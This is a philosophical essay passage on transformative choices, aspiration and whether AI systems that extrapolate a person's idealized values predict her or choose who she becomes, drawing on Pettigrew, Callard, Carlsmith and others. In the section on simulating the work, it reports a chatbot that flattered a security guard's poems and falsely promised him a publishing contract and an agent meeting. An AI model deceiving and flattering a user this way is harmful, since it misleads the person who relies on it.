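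A similar question is whether a person's past values should count. Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and compares a person's past selves to a relative who made sacrifices for her. In his example, Roshni's late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni is almost evenly torn about going, and few people would criticise her for letting her grandmother's hopes tip the balance. Similarly, someone whose younger self practised the piano for years might reasonably give some weight to what the practice was for.

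It can also be unclear whether someone's values have changed. Bill has been an atheist all his life and is proud of facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill probably still has his old values and is tempted to act against them because he is afraid. Brenda is an atheist who converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, then is fatally injured on her way home. When she asks for a priest, she is acting on her new values. A system that predicted only their requests would treat Bill and Brenda alike, so it might give weight to religious values that Bill does not have.

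### Who benefits from the change

Pettigrew's sum counts the later Aneri's satisfaction as a reason for the present Aneri to join the police. Chan (2019) denies that benefits to a transformed self are benefits to the person choosing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Chan accepts that someone who goes through a transformation is still metaphysically the same person. But that person has a new practical identity, made up of things like core preferences and aims, and Chan thinks self-interest is concerned with practical identity. Ullmann-Margalit draws a similar distinction in *Big Decisions* between personal identity and "personality identity".

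Chan applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a non-believer should try to believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth more than anything else. Chan thinks this happiness gives the non-believer no self-interested reason to convert, because it would go to the believer he would become, who is a different self in the sense that matters. By the same reasoning, Aneri might be pleased for the contented officer she could become, as she would be for a friend, but she could not count that contentment as her own.

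This seems too strong for some benefits and harms. If the non-believer learned that he would develop a painful illness after his conversion, he would dread it for his own sake, however different his values would be by then. Chan's view is more convincing about benefits that count as benefits only under the new values. Aneri's life as an officer might be good partly because of a secure pension, which she already wants, and partly because of her pride in following orders well, which means little to her now. She has a clear self-interested reason to care about the pension, but it is doubtful whether she has one to care about the pride.

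Parfit quotes a passage from Proust that expresses the same doubt. The narrator dreads a future without the people he loves, but he dreads even more that he will no longer mind their absence, which he calls "the death of ourself". So a forecast that he will be content would make his dread worse.

Paul's main objection to Pettigrew is that the weighted sum treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. The sum has the same form as the rules economists use to combine many people's preferences. But when Aneri thinks about joining the police, she wants to know whether that life could be hers, and a fair settlement between herself and a stranger would not tell her. Pettigrew could reply that people already make such trade-offs whenever they save for old age. This reply is reasonable when the older self wants much the same things as the younger one, but weaker when the decision itself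 creates the self who approves of it. A town council would be in a similar position if it decided whether to build a casino by counting the votes of gamblers who would move there only if the casino opened.

A system advising Aneri is neither of her possible selves, so it may naturally treat them as two people with competing claims. That would suit someone who asked for a fair compromise between her present and future selves, but Nora asked what she herself would want.

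Briggs (2015) proposes a limit on which selves count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in her life over those she would have had if things had gone differently, but gives her present preferences no priority over her future ones. So if Aneri joins the police and becomes enthusiastic about the work, that enthusiasm matters as much as her earlier distaste. She need not worry about leaving it unsatisfied if she goes into conservation, because she will never have it.

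This fits the common view that nobody owes anything to the people they might have been. But it gives Aneri limited help before she decides, because her decision determines which preferences become actual. It also fits badly with extrapolation. A simulated Nora who has reflected for ten years has preferences that the real Nora may never have. Briggs's priority, applied strictly, would give those preferences little authority, however accurately the system had predicted them.

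### Being glad afterwards

People often settle hard decisions by asking whether they would be glad afterwards. Pettigrew tests this reasoning with the case of Deborah, which is based on earlier work by Harman. Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no risk. A child conceived later would be a different child. Deborah would love the child she conceived now and would not wish for another in its place, so she can truthfully say that if she conceives now, she will be glad she did, even though she clearly should wait.

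Deborah would be just as glad if she waited, because she would love the later child too, so her gladness gives her no reason to prefer either choice. On Pettigrew's account, her present preference for a child without the risk decides the matter. Looking only at how she will feel afterwards leaves this preference out.

The reasoning also compares the wrong things. Suppose that as a police officer Aneri would rate police work at 9 and conservation at 1, while as a conservation officer she would rate conservation at 6 and police work at 2. She would be glad of her choice either way, and gladder as a police officer in the sense that the gap is 8 points instead of 4. But much of that gap comes from a new dislike of conservation, which she would not have if she went into conservation. The later ratings that matter in Pettigrew's sum are the 9 she would give her life as a police officer and the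 6 she would give her life in conservation.

He makes the same point with two pills. One makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes her hate both, though she hates the ice cream slightly less. A restaurant offers her a choice of two menus, the first pill followed by sorbet or the second pill followed by ice cream. With the first menu she will wish she had the ice cream, and with the second she will be glad she isn't eating sorbet. She should obviously choose the first menu, because she will love what she eats.

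Some choices guarantee regret whichever option a person takes. Cheragh could write a novel that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards so far that she would wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. On Pettigrew's account, she has to weigh how highly she would value her life with the book and her life without it, according to the values she would have in each, and neither regret settles what she should do.

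Expecting to be glad of a decision is more useful when the decision won't change the person's values. Someone reluctant to go for a run may know that she is always glad afterwards that she went, which is good evidence that going has a value she finds hard to appreciate beforehand. Pettigrew thinks even this reasoning is incomplete unless she also considers how much she wants to stay in and how much she would value the evening if she did.

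The same problem affects a popular test for nudges, which are policies that steer people towards a choice without removing the alternatives, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein, who introduced the idea, proposed that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement. Pettigrew takes up Paul and Sunstein's 2019 objection that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed their values. Suppose a careers service nudges Aneri towards the police and she later thanks it. She would also have thanked it if it had nudged her towards conservation.

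Nora's system could make the same mistake. In the predictions imagined earlier, she would come to favour whichever life she had led. The system could truthfully tell her that she would be glad if she had a child and also glad if she didn't. If it mentioned only one of these forecasts, it could sway her decision without saying anything false.

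## Can a person reason her way toward values she does not yet grasp?

Pettigrew's Aneri makes one choice between two jobs, and her training then gives her new values. Many people acquire values differently. They start with a faint sense that something is worth caring about, then spend months or years trying to care about it properly. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) treats this effort as a kind of learning. If that is right, a person may have reason to trust some of her possible later selves more than others.

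### A student in a music class

Callard's main example of aspiration is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the student Jane and her classmate Brad. Both want a good grade. Brad would happily get one without learning to appreciate music, but Jane would refuse any shortcut that meant not learning to. When a symphony drags, she promises herself chocolate if she keeps listening. She arranges to meet a friend at a concert so she can't go to a film instead, and once there she pinches herself to stay awake. Someone who already loved music wouldn't need to do any of this. If Brad asked Jane what she expected to get out of the class, she couldn't give an answer she found satisfying.

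In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard rejects two simple accounts of how people like Jane change. The first is that outside forces, such as a good teacher, give Jane the new value, but this leaves out how hard she works. The second is that Jane decides to love music. But she has little basis for that decision until she grasps what is good about music, and by then she will already love it. Callard had the same experience with philosophy, and would have chosen it at the start if she could have known then what being a philosopher was like.

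Callard therefore thinks that Paul's model, in which a person makes a single choice and the experience then changes her, starts too late. A review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine attributes a similar picture to Ullmann-Margalit. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, explains how Callard would describe becoming a parent. People imagine having a child, read about it, and watch other people's children with their own future in mind. They may eventually say "let's go for it", but by then the change is well under way. Sometimes there is no moment of decision, as when someone realises that she has been trying for a while to be less spiteful towards her husband.

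Callard's account fits Jane better than it fits parents. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a long critique of the book, points out that Jane can drop her class after a few weeks and that a babysitter can go home. Having a child is a more sudden commitment and harder to reverse, and many parents report that they changed the instant they first saw their newborn. Callard may be right about how people approach parenthood even if much of the change comes suddenly.

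### Ambition

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, which aims at a large change whose value the person already grasps. Someone who wants to make a million dollars, and knows exactly what she will get out of it, is ambitious. If she succeeds, she will value the money for the same reasons she did when she was younger. Callard also discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. His parents discouraged him, and he worked in Silicon Valley and on Wall Street before enrolling in clown school. He had to resist a lot of pressure but had very little to learn about what he wanted. A system extrapolating his values could have found that wish before he acted on it, much as it could have found Fred's wish for the diamond.

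Jane's uncertainty also goes beyond having a vague goal. Someone planning an entertaining evening may not have decided between a party and a quiet film, but she knows she will enjoy either more if she finishes her work first, so her indecision doesn't affect her reason for working. Jane's uncertainty extends to her reasons for everything she does for the class. Callard says that, if pressed, Jane would admit that she doesn't really know why she is buying a bus pass to get there.

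Ambition can turn into an effort to grasp new values, and the reverse can also happen. A person may enter a profession for its status and discover how much she has to learn about what is good in it. Or Jane may come to understand exactly why she wants to play a Schubert sonata well, years before she can, and from then on she is ambitious. An observer could easily confuse the two kinds of effort, since Jane and Brad hand in the same homework and would act differently only if someone offered them a shortcut.

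### A reason with two faces

Jane needs some reason to do tonight's listening. Callard says she has a proleptic reason, meaning one that she recognises as an imperfect version of a reason she hopes to have later. Its proximate face appeals to Jane as she is now, and includes the grade, the chocolate and her wish to seem cultured. Its distal face is the value of music as she hopes one day to hear it. She would be claiming to love music more than she does if she mentioned only its value, and describing Brad if she mentioned only the grade. Callard denies that Jane just has both reasons side by side, because that would describe a music lover who also happened to want a good grade, whereas Jane is embarrassed that grades move her and is trying to become someone who listens without them.

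Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, uses cases of people learning to value something new to argue against internalism, the view that a person has reason to do only what she could arrive at by "procedurally rational extrapolation" from her current desires. Callard argues that such learning is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. For example, Anne and Sue enjoy music equally, but Sue is satisfied with how much she enjoys it and Anne is trying to enjoy it more, so only Anne has a reason to take a music class. Callard compares Anne to an arrow in flight. A list of her present desires would not show where she is heading, just as a list of the arrow's positions would not show that it is moving.

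### The dilemma of self-creation

It is still puzzling how anyone could produce a new value in herself. Callard adapts the problem from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who used it to attack moral responsibility. Either Jane's old values imply the new one or they don't. If she has always wanted to be cultivated and works out that a cultivated person loves music, she has only followed through on a value she already had, not created a new one. If nothing she cares about supports loving music, but she wakes up one morning loving it, then the value is new but she did not produce it herself.

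A conflict among a person's old values doesn't explain how she could reason her way to new ones. Jane might want to be cultivated and also despise concerts. If she overcomes her contempt because being cultivated matters more to her, she is still deciding by her old values. If she can't decide by them, her choice is arbitrary. Joseph Raz compares adopting a goal to making a promise, which gives a person a reason she did not have before, and Chang has a related view about commitment. But Callard asks why the person made the promise. If an earlier commitment explains it, the same question arises about that commitment, and so on back to when she was too young to have committed to anything.

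Jane might also notice that her values would fit together better if she loved music, but this only gives her a reason to think she ought to love it. Valuing something involves feeling as well as judgement, and Callard points out that deciding one ought to feel something usually doesn't produce the feeling. Similarly, a system that worked out the most coherent version of Jane's values could identify the missing value, but learning which one it was wouldn't make her hold it.

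Callard resolves this by separating two requirements. Continuity requires that one self's values depend on the other's, since otherwise the change is random. Novelty requires the later self to have a value that does not depend on the earlier self's values. These conflict only if the dependence must run from the later self to the earlier one. Callard reverses it, so that the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to live up to it. Jane hopes that the music lover she is trying to become would approve of her, instead of approving of that music lover in advance. When she pinches herself at a concert, she isn't appreciating music, but the pinch counts as a response to music because it is a step towards listening without pinching herself.

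In Callard's account, Jane's dim interest in music causes her to practise listening, and the practice causes her later love of music. That love is the standard for judging whether the practice succeeded, but it does not cause the practice. Similarly, a child's wobbly attempts at the letter *g* lead to her adult handwriting, but her teacher judges them by the finished letter.

Someone could argue that music's value already exists and guides Jane directly, without help from her future self. Callard replies that a novice responds to music in odd ways, such as by seeking her teacher's approval, and that these make sense as responses to music only in light of the fuller response they lead to. That seems right, but the fuller response doesn't have to be Jane's. Her teacher already loves music and could serve as the standard. This matters if Jane gives up, because she will then have no later self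 who loves music and can set the standard.

### What Jane already has

Wolfson and Katsafanas both think that ordinary reasons are enough to explain what Jane does. Wolfson's main objection is that Jane already partly understands music. Jane could say that a piece she heard last month has made her curious, or that her friends get more out of concerts than she does and she wants to know what she is missing. These are good reasons for someone who is learning. Wolfson thinks that by describing them as placeholders for a later reason, Callard treats partial understanding as no understanding.

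Wolfson also finds it strange that Callard's student doesn't seem to like music. The student bribes herself to listen and worries about her own shortcomings, whereas people falling in love aren't bored. Such students exist, but Wolfson thinks they act out of dissatisfaction with themselves. Anne's dissatisfaction likewise distinguishes her from Sue, and it is part of her present state of mind. Wolfson adds that Callard says too little about how aspiration begins. Usually something from outside, such as a striking performance, interests a person before she sets out to change.

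Katsafanas gives his own running as an example. He used to hate it, but he liked being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he had enough reason to run. As he got fitter, running became less unpleasant, and he began to enjoy things about it that he had not noticed before, such as holding himself to his course despite the pain. He had ordinary reasons throughout, though they changed. He also doubts that mixed motives require a special kind of reason. A skilled athlete wants to win and also wants a real chance of losing, and these two desires together give him a reason to seek out strong opponents. It is also not unusual to understand a goal only partly. Someone arguing with a friend may know that they are arguing about who was at fault but not realise that she herself is jealous.

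These criticisms are fairly convincing against proleptic reasons as a separate category, but they don't show that a person's old values contain her new ones. Katsafanas's early reasons made it sensible to start running, but he probably could not have worked out from them that he would come to enjoy persisting through pain, which he discovered by running. This suggests a simpler way out of Strawson's dilemma, which is that old values can make it reasonable to begin something without implying the values a person will end up with.

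Callard's argument threatens extrapolation that reasons only from a person's current desires. A system that worked this way would probably miss Jane's later love of music, but one that also modelled several years of listening might predict it, whether Callard or the critics are right about Jane's reasons.

### Following where an aspirant points

Callard writes about how people change themselves, so any conclusion about systems that predict people's values is an inference from her work. One such inference supports extrapolation. Jane already treats the person she hopes to become as a better judge of music than she is now. If a system predicts what that person would value and gives that person's judgement extra weight, it is using a judge to whom Jane already defers.

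This could help a system choose between later selves. Police training would make Aneri value conformity, but she isn't trying to value it, whereas Jane has been working for months towards a love of music. A system could reasonably give more weight to values that a person is already trying to acquire. But this would not help Nora much, because she feels no strong pull towards having a child or staying childless. Callard thinks people can aspire in either direction. Some who fiercely guard their independence become wonderful parents, and some infertile couples who had built their future around children learn to embrace a life without them. If Nora were working towards one of these lives, the system could give more weight to the values that go with it.

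Even Jane's target is not fully definite. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers AI advisers that would build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and give advice that narrows the gap between them. Lang warns that the second model may be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory, and that people keep revising who they want to be. The adviser has to decide whether to follow each revision or hold the user to her original values, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem.

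There may be several good answers even if Jane never revises her goal. Suppose one teacher would lead her to love Bach and find opera overblown, while another would lead her to love opera and find Bach dry. Either way, she could later say sincerely that this was what she had been after all along. But all she has now is an inkling that classical music is worth loving, which doesn't favour either outcome.

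A system could also misread what someone is aspiring to. Callard admires how Socrates deals with Alcibiades, a young politician who would rather die than rule only Greece. Socrates tries to show him that in wanting to rule the world he really wants wisdom. Callard sees Alcibiades as torn between honour and philosophy, but Wolfson doubts that he wants philosophy at all. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades feels ashamed of his life when he is with Socrates and returns to it as soon as he leaves. When Socrates suggests thinking things through together, Alcibiades is mainly frustrated that they still haven't slept together. If two philosophers can disagree this much about one character's desires, the designers of a system could easily mistake their own favourite values for a user's aspirations.

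### The work that a forecast leaves out

Callard's comparison between an aspirant and a patient supports a less favourable inference. A patient can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor, because she knows she wants to be cured and doesn't need to be able to cure herself. But Jane is trying to appreciate music herself, so she can't leave that to her teacher. The teacher can help only by gradually letting go, as an adult does with a child learning to ride a bicycle. If a system correctly predicts that Jane will love Beethoven's late quartets in five years, and so fills her evenings with them now, she will probably be bored, because the system is treating a value she hopes to acquire as one she already has.

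In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) applies Callard's work to AI guidance. Ji argues that even if a system can estimate someone's chances of success on each path, those estimates cannot settle what it will mean for her to become the person who lives the predicted future.

Neither point makes the forecast false, and Jane could use it sensibly, for example to choose a teacher. A harder problem is that her work may fail. Wolfson says that a student whose enthusiasm runs out may decide she gave music a fair try and it isn't for her. Suppose the system gives Jane a 30 per cent chance of coming to love classical music, a 50 per cent chance of giving up, and a 20 per cent chance of discovering that she would rather dance. Jane will then most likely end up indifferent to classical music. The system could treat her indifference as what she values after giving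 music a proper try, or as a failure to learn. Callard's account seems to support the second answer, because the self who sets the standard is the one Jane was trying to become. But a system that gave this answer would be singling out the 30 per cent of futures in which she succeeds, and nothing in the forecast justifies that.

Callard has a reason for treating success differently. For Callard, aspiring is a way of learning about value, and "you cannot learn what is not the case", so nobody can aspire to bad values. Thomason explains that, on this view, a would-be gangster can only be ambitious, because being a gangster has no value for him to learn about. Thomason worries that this leaves out goods that are not respectable. The singer Lemmy Kilmister wanted Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world, and it is not obvious why the band could not have aspired to that. A system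 that followed Callard would have to decide which things are worth valuing before it could tell whether a later self had learned something or merely changed.

Some people also aspire to things they can't combine. Suppose Owen feels drawn to monastic life when he is on retreat and to fatherhood when he is with his nephews. He partly grasps both and works at both, praying every morning and spending his weekends with the boys. Whichever life he chose, the person he might become would think the other life missed what matters most. A system that followed Owen's aspirations would have to follow both, but he can live only one of these lives.

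### Simulating the work

A system could respond by simulating the work itself, including Jane's first dull evening, her teacher's encouragement and the week when she nearly gives up. It would run the simulation many times to estimate how often she succeeds, fails or changes direction. Callard's account doesn't rule this out, since it allows an ordinary causal explanation of how Jane's present desires lead to her later ones. If Katsafanas is right, a good enough simulation would also capture what makes her progress rational, because she would have ordinary reasons at each stage and the system could track how they change.

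Callard would object to modelling each step in isolation, because she thinks every step is part of Jane's single effort to love music. Such a model might explain Jane's listening by the chocolate on Monday and the grade on Tuesday, and she would end up loving music without ever having aimed to. A better simulation could include her effort and the shortcuts she would refuse, but the system would first need to detect that she was really making that effort.

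It may be hard to establish whether a person has reasoned her way toward a new value. Thomason, who uses the example of learning to like yoga, asks how anyone can tell aspiring from pretending. A beginner may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and her friends may suspect that she just wants to look healthy. Looking back doesn't always settle the question, because a person can come to like something she never aspired to. Someone who starts exercising at dawn because she has no other free time might later find that she likes being a morning person. If a later self's authority depends on whether the person aspired to become her, a simulation could predict someone's values correctly without showing how much those values should count.

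The designers would also have to decide who else is in the simulation. Callard stresses that aspirants depend on teachers, friends and mentors, partly because they can't yet judge their own progress. Jane might give up under a harsh teacher and carry on under a patient one. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and arranged a meeting with an agent, which never took place. He eventually took more than 500 pages of chat records to the company's office and asked for an explanation. If designers simulated his future as a poet, the result would depend heavily on whether the simulated readers were more honest than the chatbot.

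Even if a perfectly simulated Jane spent five years learning to follow a fugue, the real Jane would be no better at it and would still be promising herself chocolate. She could treat the result as a reason to keep listening for another month, as she might treat a recommendation from a friend who knows her well, and stop if nothing came of it. But if a simulated Nora came to value parenthood by raising a child, the real Nora could not try parenthood for a month and then stop.

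## When is an extrapolation a prediction, and when does it choose who the person becomes?

Even if a flawless simulation showed Nora that raising a child would lead her to value things she does not value now, she would still face the question of whether she would have discovered how much those things matter or the years would simply have changed her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three cases in which someone knows what he would come to value and still faces this question.

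### Insight or distortion

An altruist learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The book contains no falsehoods or logical errors. He now considers it a kind of brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him a better way to live. Carlsmith asks whether an idealization procedure for this man should include reading the book.

Carlsmith also imagines machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in them regularly come to see that time as the highest good, because their brains receive a much stronger version of the reward signal they get from travel, good food or love. Someone who now cares about many things besides pleasure knows that the machine would convert him too. Afterward, he might be addicted and glad of it, or he might have learned how good the experience is.

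The remaining case starts from the requirement that an idealized self have full information. No human brain could hold it all, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self has firm preferences, although Rosati and Sobel doubted that a fully informed self could compare lives at all. It wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something the actual Carlsmith has no concepts for. It tells him the result is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that the result probably isn't conscious. The actual Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. His giant self replies that this would be a dreadful mistake, and he knows he would agree if he were enhanced the same way. He still can't tell whether his giant self has seen something precious or its values have become alien to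 his.

Whether persuasion would have worked regardless of its content is an imperfect test for distortion. If an orator could convince people of anything, his success is no evidence for what he says. But some ordinary love would also count as distortion under this test. People grow attached to whichever town they live in as children, and Pettigrew's Deborah would love whichever child she had, yet few would call either brainwashing. The novel would not count as distortion, because it converts readers through its particular content, even though the altruist has good reason to fear it.

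Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into the part of its code that stores its goal. An engineer could give Clippy far more knowledge, leave that part alone, and predict what it would do without having to decide what it values. Fred's case with the two boxes comes close to this, since he wants the diamond throughout. But people don't store their goals separately. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and an idealization procedure has to derive a set of goals from them. Its designers can't just require that the person's values stay unchanged, because the procedure is supposed to determine what those values are.

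### Where a choice can enter

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates deciding what an AI should aim at from finding out what people want, and adds a further problem when the aim changes over time. Better forecasts would help a system find out what Nora wants and how that will change, but its designers would still have to choose which version of Nora to forecast. That choice involves at least four decisions.

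| Decision | Example for Nora |
|---|---|
| Which experiences to include | Whether she raises a child or only reads about it |
| What order to put them in | Whether she nurses her father before or after working abroad |
| When to stop | After one year as a parent or after twenty |
| Which resulting attitudes to count | What she judges best, what she wants, or what she would do |

An extrapolation that includes only thinking and reading would leave out some values, even if it seems safest. In *Wisdom and Perspective*, Tiberius (2005) discusses Ruben Iglesias, a character in Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto*. He has spent months as a hostage in his own house, and when his captors let him outside, he notices the plants in his garden as if for the first time. Another hostage, a reserved businessman, discovers romantic love. He could not have discovered it by reflecting on his life, because he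 didn't know that anything was missing. Tiberius concludes that people can learn some of what is valuable only by becoming absorbed in it.

If this is right, a good procedure has to include some experiences as well as thinking. But nobody would insist that ideal reflection include months as a hostage, even though captivity taught these men something. The designers therefore have to choose which experiences to include and in what order. Even with only ten candidates, there are 5,040 ways to choose four and put them in order.

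The stopping point also matters because, as Tiberius argues, nobody can take up every perspective at once, so a good life moves between them. Someone absorbed in a difficult climb isn't weighing it against time with her family, and if she starts to, she is no longer absorbed. Ruben is right to enjoy his flowers, but thinking of little else once he was back at work would not obviously be good for him. A procedure that stopped while he was in the garden would probably rank plants above politics, and one that stopped during an election might do the opposite. Even if it stopped at a moment of calm reflection, his judgement might still depend on which perspective he remembered most vividly.

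Even at a fixed stopping point, a person's attitudes can conflict. After ten years as a mother, Nora might judge that her family should come first, long to get away from them, and turn down every chance to do so. The designers could require her attitudes to be consistent, but there are often several ways to make them so. Carlsmith's Francene prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of them. Reversing the first puts San Francisco on top, reversing the second puts Los Angeles on top, and reversing the third puts New York on top.

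Philosophers usually deal with conflicts among their moral views by looking for a reflective equilibrium, in which their intuitions about particular cases fit their general principles. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith explains that intuitions carry weight but can be overridden, and that a principle's simplicity can count in its favour. He adds that philosophers can endorse different ways of fitting everything together. A system could calculate where each way would lead Nora, but the calculation would not determine which one to use.

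### Twenty-four orders

Path dependence means that the values a person ends up with depend on which experiences she has and in what order. In an everyday example from Carlsmith, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else that year, he might now have quite different views.

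A small model shows how path dependence affects an extrapolation. Suppose Nora's reflection consists of four experiences: nursing her father through his last illness, working abroad for a year, looking after her sister's baby for a month, and reading a lot of philosophy. She has all four in every version, but they can come in any of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. A perfect forecast shows that each order leads her to put either her independence first (value X) or family first (value Y).

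She ends with Y only if she nurses her father before she goes abroad and the baby does not come last. Once she has been abroad, she is too used to living on her own terms, and if the baby comes last, her views have already set. She nurses her father before going abroad in 12 of the 24 orders, and the baby comes last in 3 of those 12. So 9 orders end in Y and the other 15 end in X.

If the system counts every order equally, X wins with 15 of the 24 orders, or 62.5 per cent. But the orders are not equally likely. Nora's father is already ill, and her employer has no foreign posts until next year. Suppose that, without intervention, she would have a 70 per cent chance of following one of the 9 orders that end in Y.

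| How the system weights the orders | X: independence first | Y: family first |
|---|---|---|
| Every order equally | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| By how likely Nora is to follow each one unaided | 30% | 70% |

Both rows are correct. The top row gives the share of possible orders that end in each value, and the bottom row gives the chance that Nora would end up with each value if left to herself. But she asked what she would value after full reflection, and the system can't answer that until someone decides how to weight the orders.

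Weighting by likelihood is more plausibly a forecast of Nora's actual life, but it makes her reflective values depend on her employer's plans. If a foreign post opened up next week, the likely order would change and X might win, even though Nora's character had not changed. Equal weighting avoids this kind of luck, but it depends on how the designers divide up her experiences. If they treated her reading as two experiences instead of one, there would be 120 orders, and 72 of them would end in X under the same rule. X's share would fall to 60 per cent, even though Nora read the same books.

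Suppose that all 24 orders ended in X. Every set of weights would then give X 100 per cent, so the designers could not affect the answer through the order, even by accident. They could still affect it by choosing the four experiences. If one experience were a month of heroin, every order might end with Nora wanting more heroin, and the agreement among the 24 would not make that desire an insight. Carlsmith similarly worries that some idea might be so infectious that it would take over every version of him on the way to full information.

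### Three ways to justify a procedure

The designers could defend their decisions by appealing to something that doesn't depend on Nora's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate. A fully informed person makes no mistakes about how to get what she wants. And if there is no independent truth about value, she has nothing left to find out once she knows all the facts.

However, Nora could know everything about parenthood and independence and still be unable to decide between them, because knowing the facts doesn't resolve a conflict between things she wants for their own sake. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. So little of the resulting mind would come from the ant that it would be strange to give it any authority over how the ant should live, and it isn't obvious why people are different.

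Designers usually give the idealized person extra traits, such as empathy, a vivid imagination or calm. Carlsmith asks why they should consult a person who is calm instead of one who is agitated. Requiring calm may well be right, but it is already a value judgement. Designers also can't simply borrow standards from science, such as simplicity. Physicists may have good reason to prefer simple theories if those theories tend to be true. But if there is no independent truth about value, that reason doesn't apply to simple moral principles.

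Alternatively, the designers could use whatever procedure Nora already favours. This makes the result more clearly hers, and CEV's clauses about the people we wish we were and how we wish to be extrapolated rest on the same idea. But Nora may be as undecided about procedures as she is about children. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting method and decides to settle the matter by voting with the best method. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of giving AI a fixed set of values, similarly argues that preferences for how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and that people disagree about them too.

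This approach also gives special authority to a person's wishes about her own desires. Carlsmith's Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail, and she wishes she didn't have it. Most people would say her wish should take priority over the desire. But a woman whose family taught her to be ashamed of ambition might want a career and wish she didn't want one. It is much less clear that her wish should take priority, even though she is judging her desire in the same way Harriet is.

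Using Nora's present preferences about procedures for reflection would also mean that those preferences could not be wrong. But she might trust a procedure until she learned that it would lead her to drop her oldest friends, and then reasonably doubt it. Some people would even choose a procedure that shielded their beliefs from all contrary evidence, so their idealized selves would stay misinformed.

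The claim that such people would choose a better procedure if they reflected more appeals to their idealized attitudes, so it is circular until someone specifies which kind of reflection to use. The designers could try to avoid the circularity by looking for a procedure that people endorse having gone through once they come out of it. Carlsmith objects that this endorsement is too easy to produce. Anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as an awakening. The reader of the egoist novel would likewise be glad he had read it.

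Both of Nora's ten-year processes could pass this test, because she would come to favour whichever life she had led and so approve of the process that made her favour it. The test still counts against a process that the resulting person condemns, such as an addiction that the addict wishes had never started. But if all 24 orders in the model passed, the test would not help us choose between X and Y.

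A stricter version would require Nora, at each stage, to approve the next small change in herself before it happens. This would stop anyone from brainwashing her in a single step. But a person can accept fifty small changes in turn and become someone she would have refused to become at the start. A different series of changes, each equally acceptable to her at the time, might have had a different result.

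Adding more checks to a process of reflection doesn't give it a natural stopping point. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself reflecting for a thousand years, while ten more copies spend another thousand years checking each step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Real inquiries can reasonably stop when time or money runs out, but it would be odd if what is valuable for Carlsmith depended on the size of the budget.

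### Whether the choice of procedure matters

These objections would matter much less if most reasonable procedures led Nora to the same conclusion, because it would then hardly matter that nobody could say which procedure was right. The simulated Noras all start with the same brain, upbringing and values, and as they learn more, they will correct many of the same mistakes. A lot of apparent disagreement about values comes from such mistakes. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

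Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that people will come to agree about what makes the future good. The essay compares reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but this is little evidence of how close they will be after a hundred miles. Similarly, people may agree now only because they have done little reflecting. In the simplest random walk, where every step has the same length and a random direction, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a walker is typically about 10 steps away after 100 steps and about 100 steps away after 10,000.

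If good arguments pull people towards the same conclusions, long reflection could bring their views closer together. But Forethought points out that people can differ in how much they trust their intuitions, which arguments persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. If there is no independent standard for any of these, more reflection may never remove the differences.

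Forethought asks whether different people would agree about the best possible future, where even small disagreements could mean losing most of the value. Nora's question is easier because only her own possible selves need to agree, and only about one decision, so she has more reason to hope for convergence. Whether they would agree is still an empirical question, and they would not if reading for ten years and raising a child for ten years led her to opposite values. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that helps people flourish, aims to support people's varied goals as they develop, without assuming that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent end point.

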